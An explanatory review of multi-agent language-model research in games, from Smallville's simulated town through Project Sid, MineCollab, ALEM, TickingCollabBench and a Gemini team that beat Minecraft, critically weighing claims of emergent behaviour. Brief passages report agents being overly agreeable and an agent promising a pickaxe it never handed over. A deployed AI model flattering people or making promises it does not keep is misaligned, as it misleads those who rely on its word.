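The interviews tested each resident separately. To see whether the residents behaved like a community, Park and colleagues followed two pieces of news through a single two-day run. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she was planning a Valentine's Day party. By the end, eight of the 25 residents (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 (52%) knew about the party. The researchers traced every correct answer to a conversation, so none was a guess.

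They also counted the pairs of residents who knew of each other and divided by the number of possible pairs:

density = 2E / (V · (V − 1))

Smallville's 25 residents form 300 possible pairs. The network density, or the share of pairs who knew each other, rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222). This is a generous measure of a relationship, because it counts two residents who have exchanged names in the park the same as close friends. Of the 453 answers residents gave about one another, six were hallucinated.

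Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating the cafe with Maria's help. Maria invited Klaus. Of the 12 residents who had heard about the party from others, five came. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three mentioned other commitments, including a painter who was preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

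The researchers seeded the party by giving Isabella the intention to hold it at the cafe from five to seven o'clock on 14 February. They also wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her biography, though the paper's abstract mentions the party as the only seed. Sam's candidacy and the friendships through which news could travel came from the agents' initial memories. The invitations, the decorating and Maria's decision to bring Klaus emerged from these starting conditions.

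The spread of news is less surprising than the party, because Isabella worked in a cafe where many residents had lunch and the system was designed to let agents talk and remember. The researchers did not repeat the run without reflection or planning, so it is unclear whether either was necessary for the party. They also did not repeat it with the same settings to find out how often five guests would turn up. Repeating the run was difficult because simulating the two days took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars.

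### What went wrong in Smallville

Some of the failures came from retrieval. Rajiv, the painter, said he hadn't been following the election, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he didn't remember whether there was a party. Residents seldom invented whole events, but they added details. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although he had never mentioned one. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

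Residents also made mistakes about places. As they learned about more of the town, some began to have lunch in the bar. A few entered shops after closing time. Some walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. Park and colleagues suggest that a clearer description, such as "one-person bathroom", would prevent this.

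The residents were also too agreeable, possibly because developers train chat models to be polite and helpful. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him. Other residents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to Isabella's party, and she rarely refused. She eventually described herself as very interested in literature, although this was not part of her character. This agreeableness weakens the party as evidence of social coordination, because residents may have volunteered to decorate the cafe only because they tended to agree to almost anything.

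### Project Sid and the PIANO architecture

Project Sid applied the idea in Minecraft, with much larger groups of agents. It was developed by Altera, a start-up led by the neuroscientist Robert Yang. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Yang closed his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2023 to concentrate on the company. Ahn, Becker and colleagues published the technical report, *Project Sid*, in October 2024.

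Minecraft runs in real time, so a character may need to flee from a monster while it is still planning for the next day. Project Sid therefore uses PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), a scaffold of ten modules that run at the same time and at different speeds. They include memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution. Many modules use the same language model with different prompts, while the reflexes use small, fast neural networks. All of the modules read and update a shared record of the agent's state.

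Modules that run separately can contradict each other. In an example from the Project Sid report, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her talking module replies "Sure thing!" while the module that controls her actions sends her off to explore, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. A single false statement like hers can mislead a whole group. One call to the model could produce both the words and the action, but the researchers argue that this becomes impractical when an agent must also control its gaze, face and limbs.

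PIANO instead has a cognitive controller, a module that receives filtered information and makes the main decisions. It sends each decision to the other modules, and the talking module must base its speech on it. If the controller decides to give Bob the pickaxe, Abby both promises it and hands it over. The designers can also use the filter to influence behaviour. For example, they can make an agent sociable by ensuring that social information always reaches the controller.

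Yang described another example in an interview with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025). A number representing boredom rises over time and falls whenever a language model classifies an event as interesting. When the number reaches a threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored".

None of the experiments in the report removed the controller. Even the stripped-down version of PIANO used as a baseline kept it, along with memory and skill execution. The results can therefore show what some of the other modules contributed, but only the design and examples support the claim that the controller keeps speech and action consistent.

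### Items and opinions

The first experiment measured how well agents could play Minecraft alone. The researchers placed 25 agents too far apart to interact, started them with empty inventories, and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, the agents had collected an average of 17 different items. The best had collected 30 to 40, which Ahn and colleagues compare to what a person with some experience of the game would collect. Some agents that started in difficult places, such as caves, had fewer than five. Agents collected fewer kinds of item without the action-awareness module, which compares what an agent expected to happen with what did happen.

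In a longer run, 49 agents collected about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items in four hours. This was the combined total of agents playing under the same solitary conditions, so it does not measure teamwork. The result also depended on GPT-4o, since older models could not match it.

Altera's *What is Project Sid?* reports that agents advanced fastest through Minecraft's technology when they communicated little and focused on their own goals, but that such agents failed at collaborative tasks. In another scenario, a queen gave orders to managers, who passed them on to workers. One failed message could lead the whole chain further and further from the original goal. Altera gives no figures for either finding.

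Ahn and colleagues also tested whether agents could judge how others felt about them. In a small test, a chef with limited food gave more to the characters he believed liked him. In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for four hours, or 12 Minecraft days. The researchers had a language model rate each agent's likeability from its assigned traits, then compared this rating with the opinions other agents had formed of it.

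With the social modules, the correlation was 0.81, and an agent's reputation rose by 0.37 points for each extra point of likeability. Without them, the correlation was 0.62 and the rise was 0.16 points, so the agents could still tell pleasant characters from unpleasant ones to some extent, but their opinions were closer to neutral. A language model both wrote the opinions and set the "true" ratings, so part of the agreement may reflect one model's consistent idea of likeability.

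### Choosing an occupation

Next, the researchers put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes, all with the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Their memories included the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the town hall. Every five to ten seconds, the scaffold showed each agent what the others were doing and prompted it to keep or change its own goal. GPT-4o then used these goals, five at a time, to assign each agent an occupation.

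The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept the same occupation. Their actions generally matched their occupations. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and guards made fences. New occupations appeared in villages that the researchers had asked to become military or artistic, such as strategist in the military villages and curator in the artistic ones. Without the social-awareness module, the agents' occupations were much less varied and changed more often.

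The ablation is the best evidence of emergent behaviour in Project Sid. No prompt told one agent to farm and another to mine, and the differences in occupation largely disappeared when agents lacked the module for tracking what others were doing. But the prompt did constrain the "autonomous" agents, forbidding them to become builders and telling them to keep the same goal unless they had accomplished it. The instruction to keep the same goal would help to make occupations stable, but it can't fully explain the stability if the agents without the module also received it, because their occupations did not last.

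The occupation names are less informative. GPT-4o called one agent an "engineer" that wanted to build an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues concede that "farmer" would have been just as accurate. The experiment shows that the agents divided the work, but not whether this was useful, because the researchers did not measure whether the village produced more food or tools once the agents had specialised.

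### Voting on taxes

In the tax experiment, 25 citizens with assigned occupations lived under a constitution that required them to pay 20% of their possessions into a community chest. Three other agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes, and another managed the election remotely. There were no police, because enforcement would have complicated the experiment.

Each run lasted 20 minutes. Every two minutes, the citizens received a signal and had 20 seconds to pay tax. After five minutes, the software collected everyone's opinion of the constitution, and the election manager turned the opinions into amendments. The citizens voted on the amendments and received the new constitution at the halfway point. Five more rounds of tax followed.

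Before the vote, citizens paid about 20% in tax, as the law required. Afterwards, they paid more if the campaigners had favoured taxes and less if the campaigners had opposed them. In one run, the vote reduced the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%.

The researchers ran two comparisons, with four runs for each side of the campaign. In the first, they collected opinions but left the constitution unchanged. Payments stayed the same, which shows that the campaigners affected payments by changing the law and that their arguments alone were not enough. In the second, the researchers removed the social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose after the vote whichever side had campaigned. Because they removed these modules together, it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

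Ahn and colleagues state that they established taxation, voting and the constitution in advance, rather than leaving the agents to invent them. They also wrote in the prompt for Thorin, a campaigner against taxes, that the tax rate should be around 5–10%, exactly the range the citizens adopted in that run. The experiment shows that the campaigners' proposal could become law through conversation, feedback and a vote, and that agents then followed the law. It does not show whether they would have followed it if obeying had done them real harm. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had no strong drive to survive, so giving away a fifth of their possessions may have been easy.

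The rules did not tell the guard agent to watch the community chests, but in several runs it stood watch over them between tax rounds while the other agents gathered resources.

### Ideas and a religion

In the last experiment, Ahn and colleagues ran one simulation of 500 agents for two and a half hours. About 200 agents started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. A language model had generated their personalities. The researchers used another language model to summarise the agents' goals, picked out recurring themes (which they call memes) such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation", and tracked how often these occurred in each place.

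Agents in towns produced more memes than those in the countryside, even after adjusting for population. Environmental themes were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. Ahn and colleagues conclude that ideas need a certain population density to spread, and that the towns developed separate cultures.

This is possible, but the experiment had no control that could rule out simpler explanations. Each town started with only about 33 residents, whose personalities were randomly generated, so Clearwater may have received more pranksters by chance. Every agent also knew that Woodhaven was in a forest, which might have suggested environmental projects. The method also counted some things as culture that clearly weren't, such as "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", the language model's name for an error in which agents relied too much on one resource.

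The religion was Pastafarianism, a real parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers prompted 20 agents in the town of Meadowbrook to act as its priests, describing them as determined to convert as many people as possible, unable to resist inviting others, and talented at connecting the faith to other people's interests. Priests and converts spread the religion to other towns as they travelled, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours.

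An agent counted as a "direct convert" if it had used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an "indirect convert" if it had mentioned pasta or spaghetti. An agent that used the word "Pastafarian" while turning a priest down would therefore count as a direct convert. Agents could not lose convert status, so the total could never fall. The experiment is reasonable evidence that words introduced by 20 persistent speakers can spread through a population of agents. It does not show that the others adopted the religion, and the researchers did not report a run without priests or with any of the modules removed.

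Yang told Mitchell another story about the religion, from one of the team's daily test runs. Altera's chief technology officer joined the game and found torches all over the ground. The team traced the torches to some agents who couldn't find certain villagers and had reported them missing to the mayor. The mayor decided to organise a search and told his son, who had recently converted to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to place torches to guide the missing villagers home.

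Yang called this "completely emergent", and he seems to be right about the torches. The mayor and the priest had been given their jobs, but nobody had told them to hold a pasta party for lost villagers. Still, this is one memorable episode from many runs, with no count of the days when nothing similar happened.

### A civilisation of their own?

In Altera's September 2024 video promoting Project Sid, Yang called the project "the first-ever agent civilization", as Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* recorded. News reports often went further. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described a thousand agents with "total autonomy" who were "left to their own devices". Ahn and colleagues based their published analysis on simulations of at most 500 agents, because larger ones overloaded the Minecraft server and left some agents unresponsive.

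Some accounts also presented the experimenters' choices as behaviour that emerged from the agents. Fanatical Futurist (2024) listed sociability in some agents and apparent introversion in others as emergent behaviours, but the researchers had given every agent a personality, and those with introverted traits received fewer social connections. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, wrote that the agents needed "just a nudge through text prompting" to develop personalities and specialist roles. That description fits the villagers fairly well, but not the tax campaigners or the priests. Even Akkil and colleagues, writing for other researchers, include religion among the civilisation's emergent behaviours without mentioning the priests.

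TrendWatching asked how many of the agents' decisions came directly from knowledge and instructions the developers had provided. One reader on Slashdot doubted whether the religion meant anything, since Minecraft has no rules for founding one and gives players no benefit for joining. Yang did not respond to these comments directly, but Mitchell asked him a similar question in their interview, whether the team had programmed the agents to be pro-social. "Yes," Yang replied. "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social." He added that they needed little prompting, because a model that is told it is human will try to act like one, and humans are sociable.

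The technical report is more careful than the publicity. It states that the researchers introduced the religion and the tax law, and it includes many of the prompts. It also acknowledges that agents built on models trained on human writing cannot show how democracy or money might arise from nothing. The prompts and controls support the narrower conclusion that agents with some knowledge of each other can divide up work, and that groups of agents can spread and act on ideas that a few of them have been told to promote.

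### What became of Project Sid

In early 2025, Yang told Mitchell that Altera planned to continue with large simulations and bring a town of AI agents to Roblox, an online games platform. About half a million people had already tried a test version of the company's Minecraft companions, but they were often unsure how to treat companions that were more than ordinary game characters but less than human.

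By August 2025, the company had changed its name to Fundamental Research Labs and raised $33 million, as PYMNTS's *Is ‘Shortcut’ the New Excel?* reported. Its main new products were Fairies, an assistant that automates everyday computer tasks, and Shortcut, an agent for Excel spreadsheets, according to Prosus (2025), one of its investors. It still had a games team, but its commercial focus had moved from simulated villages to office work.

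## Agents that must talk to finish a task: MineCollab and its successors

MineCollab, a set of Minecraft tasks from April 2025, has a clear measure of success, unlike the village in Project Sid. Each agent gets only some of the materials or instructions, so teammates have to talk. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, built MineCollab on MINDcraft, an open-source platform that people already used to play Minecraft casually with language models.

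### Commands and conversations

A MINDcraft agent receives little information about its surroundings unless it requests it with a command. Of its 47 commands, some return information, such as what the character is carrying or which blocks are nearby, and others carry out whole actions. For example, an agent can give four oak logs to a player called Randy with a single command that specifies Randy's name, the item and the number. A program that used Mineflayer directly would have to find Randy, walk to him, locate the logs in the inventory and drop them. If no command fits, the model can write its own JavaScript. White and colleagues simplified the commands so that low scores would reflect poor collaboration rather than programming errors.

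Agents use one command to start a conversation and another to end it. Only two can talk at a time, so a team of four has to pass news along through a series of separate conversations. A conversation manager keeps agents from talking faster than they can act in the game. If both agents are busy, for example placing blocks, it pauses their conversation until they finish, and if only one is busy, it slows the replies. The opening prompt instructs the agents to start talking immediately and to share resources, so the talking is seeded by the prompt, but the agents decide for themselves who does what.

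MineCollab has three kinds of task. In cooking tasks, the agents start on a farm with crops, animals, a furnace and a chest of hard-to-find ingredients, and have to prepare several dishes. In crafting tasks, they start with different materials and have to make an object such as a bookshelf. Sometimes the software blocks an agent from looking up the recipe. In construction tasks, they build from a blueprint, but one agent may have only the stone and the other only the wood.

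A cooking or crafting team scores 1 if it has the required items before time runs out and 0 if it doesn't. A construction team receives partial credit for how closely its building matches the blueprint.

### One meal, two recipes

White and colleagues call the hardest version of the cooking tasks Hell's Kitchen. Each agent has to make a dish, but the recipe may be in its teammate's prompt. For example, Andy might have to make a cake and Jill a baked potato, while Andy has the potato recipe and Jill has the cake recipe.

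Andy should first ask Jill how to make a cake. She needs to tell him that it takes three buckets of milk, three wheat, two sugar and an egg, and that he can make the sugar from sugar cane. If she leaves out the sugar cane, Andy may search the farm for sugar that isn't there. Andy has to tell Jill to dig up a potato and bake it in the furnace. They then collect their ingredients, without taking anything the other needs, and each makes one dish. None of the steps is difficult for a Minecraft player, but the agents can fail if one of them leaves out a detail.

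The recorded failures were often simple. In one crafting task, Jill knew that a compass required four iron ingots, but Andy didn't understand this from her messages and tried to make it with two. In another, Andy had the plan for a campfire and Jill had the coal. Andy told her they could now make the campfire but never asked for the coal. Jill, who couldn't see the plan, concluded that they needed charcoal and set off to produce some. In a cooking task with three agents, Bob collected the only sugar cane, but Andy kept asking Jill for it and was still searching for more when time ran out.

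Construction teams had a different problem. One agent would lay a floor of stone and the others would tear it up.

### Results by model and team size

The main results cover teams of two to five agents, all running on the same model. The construction figures are average scores, and the other figures are the share of tasks completed.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning |
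|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 64% | 40% | 36% | 1% | 18% |
| Crafting | 47% | 17% | 16% | 0% | 28% |
| Construction | 36% | 31% | 19% | 0% | 20% |

Success in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five, although the extra agents should have been able to share the work. White and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing effort agents needed to track who had what and stay out of each other's way.

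Part of the fall may simply be due to the number of dishes. In the paper's examples, larger teams tended to have more dishes to make, and one missing dish fails the whole task. If a team has a 95% chance of making each dish, it would succeed 90% of the time with two dishes and 77% of the time with five. But 77% is still far above 30%, so coordination probably explains much of the rest.

### Does communication hold the agents back?

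The paper's best-known finding is that performance fell by as much as 15% when agents had to communicate detailed plans. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, repeats the figure. White and colleagues' appendix has a more detailed breakdown, which shows a less clear pattern and has higher overall scores than the main results.

| Access to instructions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning |
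|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, no agent blocked | 92% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| Cooking, one agent blocked | 75% | 58% | 50% | 17% |
| Cooking, both agents blocked | 67% | 83% | 33% | 0% |
| Crafting, full plan | 86% | 36% | 36% | 43% |
| Crafting, partial plan | 73% | 27% | 36% | 45% |

Claude did worse whenever it had to rely on a teammate for instructions. GPT-4o did worse in crafting but better in cooking, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed in crafting. The samples were small, with 14 crafting tasks in one condition and 11 in the other. Judging by the percentages, there were 12 cooking tasks in each of the first two conditions and six in the third. Claude's decline from 11 successes in 12 to four in six could easily be due to chance.

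Hiding a recipe from a language model is also difficult because Minecraft cake recipes are widely available online. GPT-4o may have succeeded without Jill's instructions because its training data included the recipe. If so, agents would struggle more than the experiment suggests when only a teammate has the information they need.

The evidence that the agents needed to communicate at all is much clearer. Llama 3.3 70B completed 36% of the crafting tasks with the full scaffold and none when the researchers removed communication. Success fell to 12% when they removed either the summaries of past events or the worked examples in the prompt.

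### Fine-tuning

White and colleagues also tried to teach a small model to collaborate. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on training tasks and kept its successful attempts at cooking (103) and crafting (158), along with the best quarter of its construction attempts. They then trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the agents' decisions in those attempts. The test recipes were different from those in training, so the small model could not rely on memorised recipes.

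The model improved from near zero on all three kinds of task and beat its teacher at crafting, by 28% to 16%. But its success at cooking fell from 42% when both agents had their recipes to 17% when only one did and 0% when neither did. Six tasks are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that imitation taught the model how to use the commands better than how to explain a recipe. White and colleagues conclude that teaching collaboration will take more than prompting and imitation.

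### Planning while the game keeps moving

MINDcraft can pause a conversation, but the game continues while a model generates its response. The single-agent system Voyager avoided this by pausing the Minecraft server, but with several agents, a pause for one would freeze all the others.

*Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, first released in 2025, in which each agent plans and acts at the same time by running two threads, parts of a program that operate side by side. The planning thread repeatedly sends the model the agent's latest observations, the team's messages and the action in progress. The model then proposes the next action and marks whether it is urgent. The acting thread carries out actions in the game.

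A buffer between the threads holds one action. A new proposal overwrites the old one, so outdated plans don't queue up. The character finishes what it is doing before taking the action in the buffer, unless the flag is on, in which case it stops immediately. This lets an archer shooting at a distant target stop to eat when its health runs low. A shared memory stores the team's messages and past actions, along with every agent's position, health and inventory, which it updates about once a second.

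The time saved is easy to calculate. Let Pₖ be the time needed to plan action k and Aₖ the time needed to carry it out. An agent that alternates between planning and acting takes

T = Σ (Pₖ + Aₖ)

With parallel threads, and no interruptions, it takes

T = P₁ + Σ max(Pₖ, Aₖ₋₁) + Aₙ

where the sum runs from the second action to the last. If planning takes 5 seconds and each action 20, three actions take 75 seconds in the first case and 65 in the second. Only the first plan leaves the character standing still. Li and colleagues regard this saving as secondary to the ability to react.

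Their agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model, also had an unusually powerful library of skills. When an agent requests a diamond helmet, the library works out which tools and materials are needed and completes each step. It can collect more than 790 kinds of item this way. Without this feature, a single agent could make a crafting table and usually a wooden tool, but never a stone one. The models decided which agent should fetch what, and ordinary code carried out most of the steps.

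A team of three agents averaged 14.0 minutes per task across eight collection tasks, compared with 21.8 minutes for one agent. The time fell most for a set of diamond armour, from 28.3 minutes to 13.7. For a set of iron tools it fell only from 8.5 minutes to 7.8, well within the variation between runs. Adding up the time of all three agents, the team used nearly twice as much agent time as the single agent.

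Larger teams also won more fights against Minecraft's bosses, as the success rates over 12 attempts show.

| Boss | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder Guardian | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wither | 42% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Ender Dragon | 0% | 42% | 92% | 100% |

The researchers gave these agents diamond armour, bows and other supplies and teleported them to the boss, whereas the four Gemini 4 agents had to reach the dragon by playing through the game. More archers do more damage even if they ignore each other, so the improvement is only weak evidence of coordination.

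The most direct test of parallel planning was fights between teams with identical supplies. Teams with parallel threads had a significant advantage over teams that alternated between planning and acting. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to interruptions, which let agents switch targets or heal in time. Since the opposing teams had neither parallel threads nor interruptions, the fights can't show how much each feature contributed.

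### An earlier answer: the tree in S-Agents

*S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had dealt with a different source of delay, agents waiting for each other. In some earlier systems, agents worked in rounds, and none could start a new job until the slowest had finished. In S-Agents, each agent runs as a separate process. When it finishes a job, it reports to a leader and immediately receives the next one.

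The team forms a tree, with the leader at the root and the workers as leaves. Workers may talk to each other, but only the leader can give orders. Chen and colleagues compared the tree with a chain, in which each agent hands the job to the next, and a graph, in which any agent can command any other. The graph could produce an endless loop of delegation. An agent told to make a wooden pickaxe would pass the order to another agent, which would pass it on again, so the pickaxe was never made.

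On a mining task with three workers, the tree finished in 7.5 minutes, while the other two structures took 9.3 and 29 minutes. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the researchers had to give the graph's planners GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to stop the loops. The tree also collected 50 logs in 5.1 minutes, half the time a lone agent took. It collected 50 pieces of iron in 15.3 minutes, while the lone agent repeatedly got stuck. If one worker found iron, the leader could assign it the whole job.

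The two frameworks remove different delays. A worker in S-Agents doesn't have to wait for its teammates, but it works through its list of actions before checking its progress. An agent in Li and colleagues' framework can change its plan halfway through an action, and it needs no leader because the shared memory shows what every other agent is doing. The leader in S-Agents is more useful when the work has a fixed order, as in the framework's building task, where one worker laid a stone foundation before another put up the walls.

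### ALEM: new coordination problems in every game

MineCollab's recipes stay the same from game to game, so a model can learn them in advance. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) presents ALEM, a benchmark that changes which tasks require teamwork from one game to the next. ALEM is based on Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game with much of Minecraft's mining, crafting and fighting. The game waits for every agent to choose an action, so slow models face no penalty.

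At the start of each game, the software randomly sets which objects require coordination, how many agents each one needs and what they have to do. Some tasks are handovers, in which one agent starts mining a rock and another has to finish within a short time. Others are synchronous, so the agents must act on the same target in the same step. In the stricter synchronous tasks, an agent that acts alone gets nothing. In the softer ones, it can take a small reward alone or wait for a teammate to get a larger one.

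A single number, α, sets the difficulty. Specialists always succeed at their own jobs, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. On Hard, α is 0.9, so a non-specialist succeeds one time in ten. A higher α also leaves less time for handovers and makes more tasks require the whole team. The map stays the same, so researchers can make coordination harder without making the world harder to explore.

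Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in teams that ran on one model each. They scored ordinary progress and coordination separately, as percentages of the maximum reward. These are some of the results on Hard:

| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
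| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Best reinforcement-learning agents | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |

Without any training on the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reinforcement-learning agents, which had practised for a billion steps. The maximum reward includes achievements on nine levels, most of which no team came close to, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that a team coordinated badly. Comparisons between teams are more informative, and they show that skill at the game did not guarantee good coordination. GPT-5.4 made twice as much ordinary progress as Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, but earned less than half as much reward for coordination.

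GPT-5.4's agents traded with each other more than any other team, making 48.9 trades per evaluation, but revived fallen teammates only 3.4 times. Gemini's agents made 29.3 trades and 6.9 revivals. Handovers were easier for most models than synchronous tasks, where agents had to agree on a target, get into position and act together. Gemini did best on the strict synchronous tasks but earned only 18% of the reward, and the next-best models earned 9%. On construction, which required long preparation before everyone met at the site, Gemini reached 7% and no other language model exceeded 2%.

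The average total was about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard alike. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinated too little for the difficulty setting to matter.

They then removed parts of the scaffold on Hard. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Ordinary progress changed much less, and Gemma's rose slightly. This is stronger evidence that communication helps than MineCollab's hidden recipes provide, because the same teams could still play the game without messages but did much worse on the joint tasks. MineCollab's failures show that such messages often leave out something important.

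Private notes helped Gemini more than Gemma. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell to 13.1%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Gemini used its notes to plan ahead, sometimes listing what it would do on each of the next few turns. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and other facts it would see again on the next turn. Reducing reasoning lowered both kinds of score for both models.

Adding a strong teammate did not solve the problem either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B averaged about 10.7% in separate teams, and a team combining all three scored within 0.1 points of that average. Agents running on different models may have had trouble following each other's plans.

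Tessera and colleagues did not test any Claude models and could afford only ten games per difficulty level for Gemini and GPT-5.4. The results also predate Gemini 4.

### TickingCollabBench: unlike agents and real deadlines

TickingCollabBench, also from June 2026, is set in Minecraft again and adds deadlines that can kill the team. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, generated 634 versions of three tasks. In the first, the team has to build a shelter and get everyone onto it as a flood of lava, water or snow approaches. In the second, it has to mine blocks that appear and soon vanish. In the third, it fights a boss that keeps summoning helpers. The time pressure comes from the environment, whereas in *PillagerBench* (2025) similar pressure can come from a rival team.

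The agents have different tools, speeds, health and fields of view. In one lava task, an agent with a diamond pickaxe can see 24 blocks but walks at normal speed. Another carries an axe and moves almost twice as fast, but sees only 10 blocks. The stone is far from the start, and the wood nearby would burn. A sensible team would have the first agent look for stone and tell the others where to go.

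To check that the tasks require a team, Yi and colleagues calculate how long the most capable agent would need to do all the mining or fighting alone, then divide by the time limit. If the result is above 1, one agent cannot finish in time, even if it spends no time walking or thinking. The averages for the three tasks are 1.11, 1.42 and 1.39. MineCollab's cooking and crafting tasks score higher, at 1.87 and 1.76, so TickingCollabBench is not more demanding by this measure. Its main additions are a changing world and the risk of sudden failure.

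Yi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both as a central planner for the whole team and as separate agents that negotiated with each other. They ran each arrangement in real time and with the game paused while the model was thinking. For comparison, they wrote a conventional scheduling program, the oracle, that received exact information about the approaching disaster or the appearance of blocks and monsters. GPT-5.1's success rates were:

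| Task | Central planner, paused | Central planner, real time | Separate agents, paused | Separate agents, real time | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a crisis | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Raid a boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

When the game paused, DeepSeek-R1's central planner scored 65% on the second task and 37% on the third, slightly better than GPT-5.1's, but it almost always failed in real time. A call to either model took about 20 seconds on average. The time before an irreversible failure averaged 44 seconds in the crisis task, 33 in the mining task and 25 in the boss fight, so a team might have time for only one or two decisions.

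Pausing the game removed this problem but did not bring the teams up to the oracle's level. Some of the remaining gap comes from the oracle's better information, so not all of it is a failure to coordinate. The oracle lost 41% of the boss fights, which suggests that some versions were very hard or impossible.

The separate agents usually did worse than the central planner because they spent much of their time negotiating. They were prompted to propose a plan, wait for replies and then act. Waiting uses game time even if the game pauses while the model runs. As teams grew, messages and model calls multiplied, and some runs approached the 40-minute limit on computing time. More agents still helped with mining and fighting, where they added labour. In the crisis task, extra agents generally made success less likely, since each one needed space in the shelter and one death meant failure.

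The central planner also caused delays because it could not issue new orders until every agent had finished its current job, so faster agents stood idle. S-Agents had avoided this in 2024 by giving each worker a new job as soon as it reported back. Yi and colleagues' agents also lacked the interruptible planning that Li and colleagues had developed. Their real-time scores therefore reflect the scaffold as well as the models, and a team that could plan while it moved might do considerably better with the same GPT-5.1.

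## Four agents that finished Minecraft

MineCollab's tasks last minutes, but in a run that Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, four agents entered a newly generated world with nothing and killed the Ender Dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after their first program. Faldor and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call this beating Minecraft. Players can continue after killing the dragon, but it is the game's last major challenge.

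### From diamonds to the dragon

For years, researchers measured progress in Minecraft by whether a system could get diamonds. Video PreTraining, a system from 2022, learned to use a keyboard and mouse from online videos and could craft diamond tools. Scientific American reported that Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system that started with no knowledge of the game, needed around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind Video PreTraining, told the magazine that killing the Ender Dragon would be an even bigger target.

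The closest forerunner of the Gemini team is Voyager, the 2023 agent with a library of Mineflayer skills. Voyager also had an automatic curriculum, in which the language model proposed the next task. The Gemini agents also wrote programs and reused their code, but they had no curriculum and started without a library. According to Faldor and colleagues, the longest tasks reported for Voyager and similar agents were mostly goals such as making diamond tools, which players can do without leaving the Overworld, the dimension where the game begins.

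### What the agents had to work with

Each player was a separate copy of Google DeepMind's general-purpose coding agent, powered by the Gemini 4 Argon model. Each copy ran on its own cloud machine and had its usual software tools, including a command line, file editing, version control and web search. Its memory was partly private and partly shared with the team. When an agent's context grew too long, the scaffold compacted it, so the agent had to save anything it would need later, such as unfinished work and next steps.

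The agents controlled their characters by writing programs for Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin. They set a time limit for each program, with a median of 33.5 seconds. Chat messages reached every character, but an agent saw them only with the output of its next program, so a warning could arrive too late to help.

The game ran on Easy difficulty with cheat commands disabled. The agents received only a short note about their teammates and one paragraph about the game. The paragraph set the goal of defeating the dragon, permitted "any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode", and added that "the players decide how to share the work". It assigned no roles and suggested no strategy.

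The agents also had general instructions, the same in every environment, to make reusable tools, "record lessons in a memory shared by the team" and be truthful about their results. They were to check the result of every action, test new tools on short tasks first, and not exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

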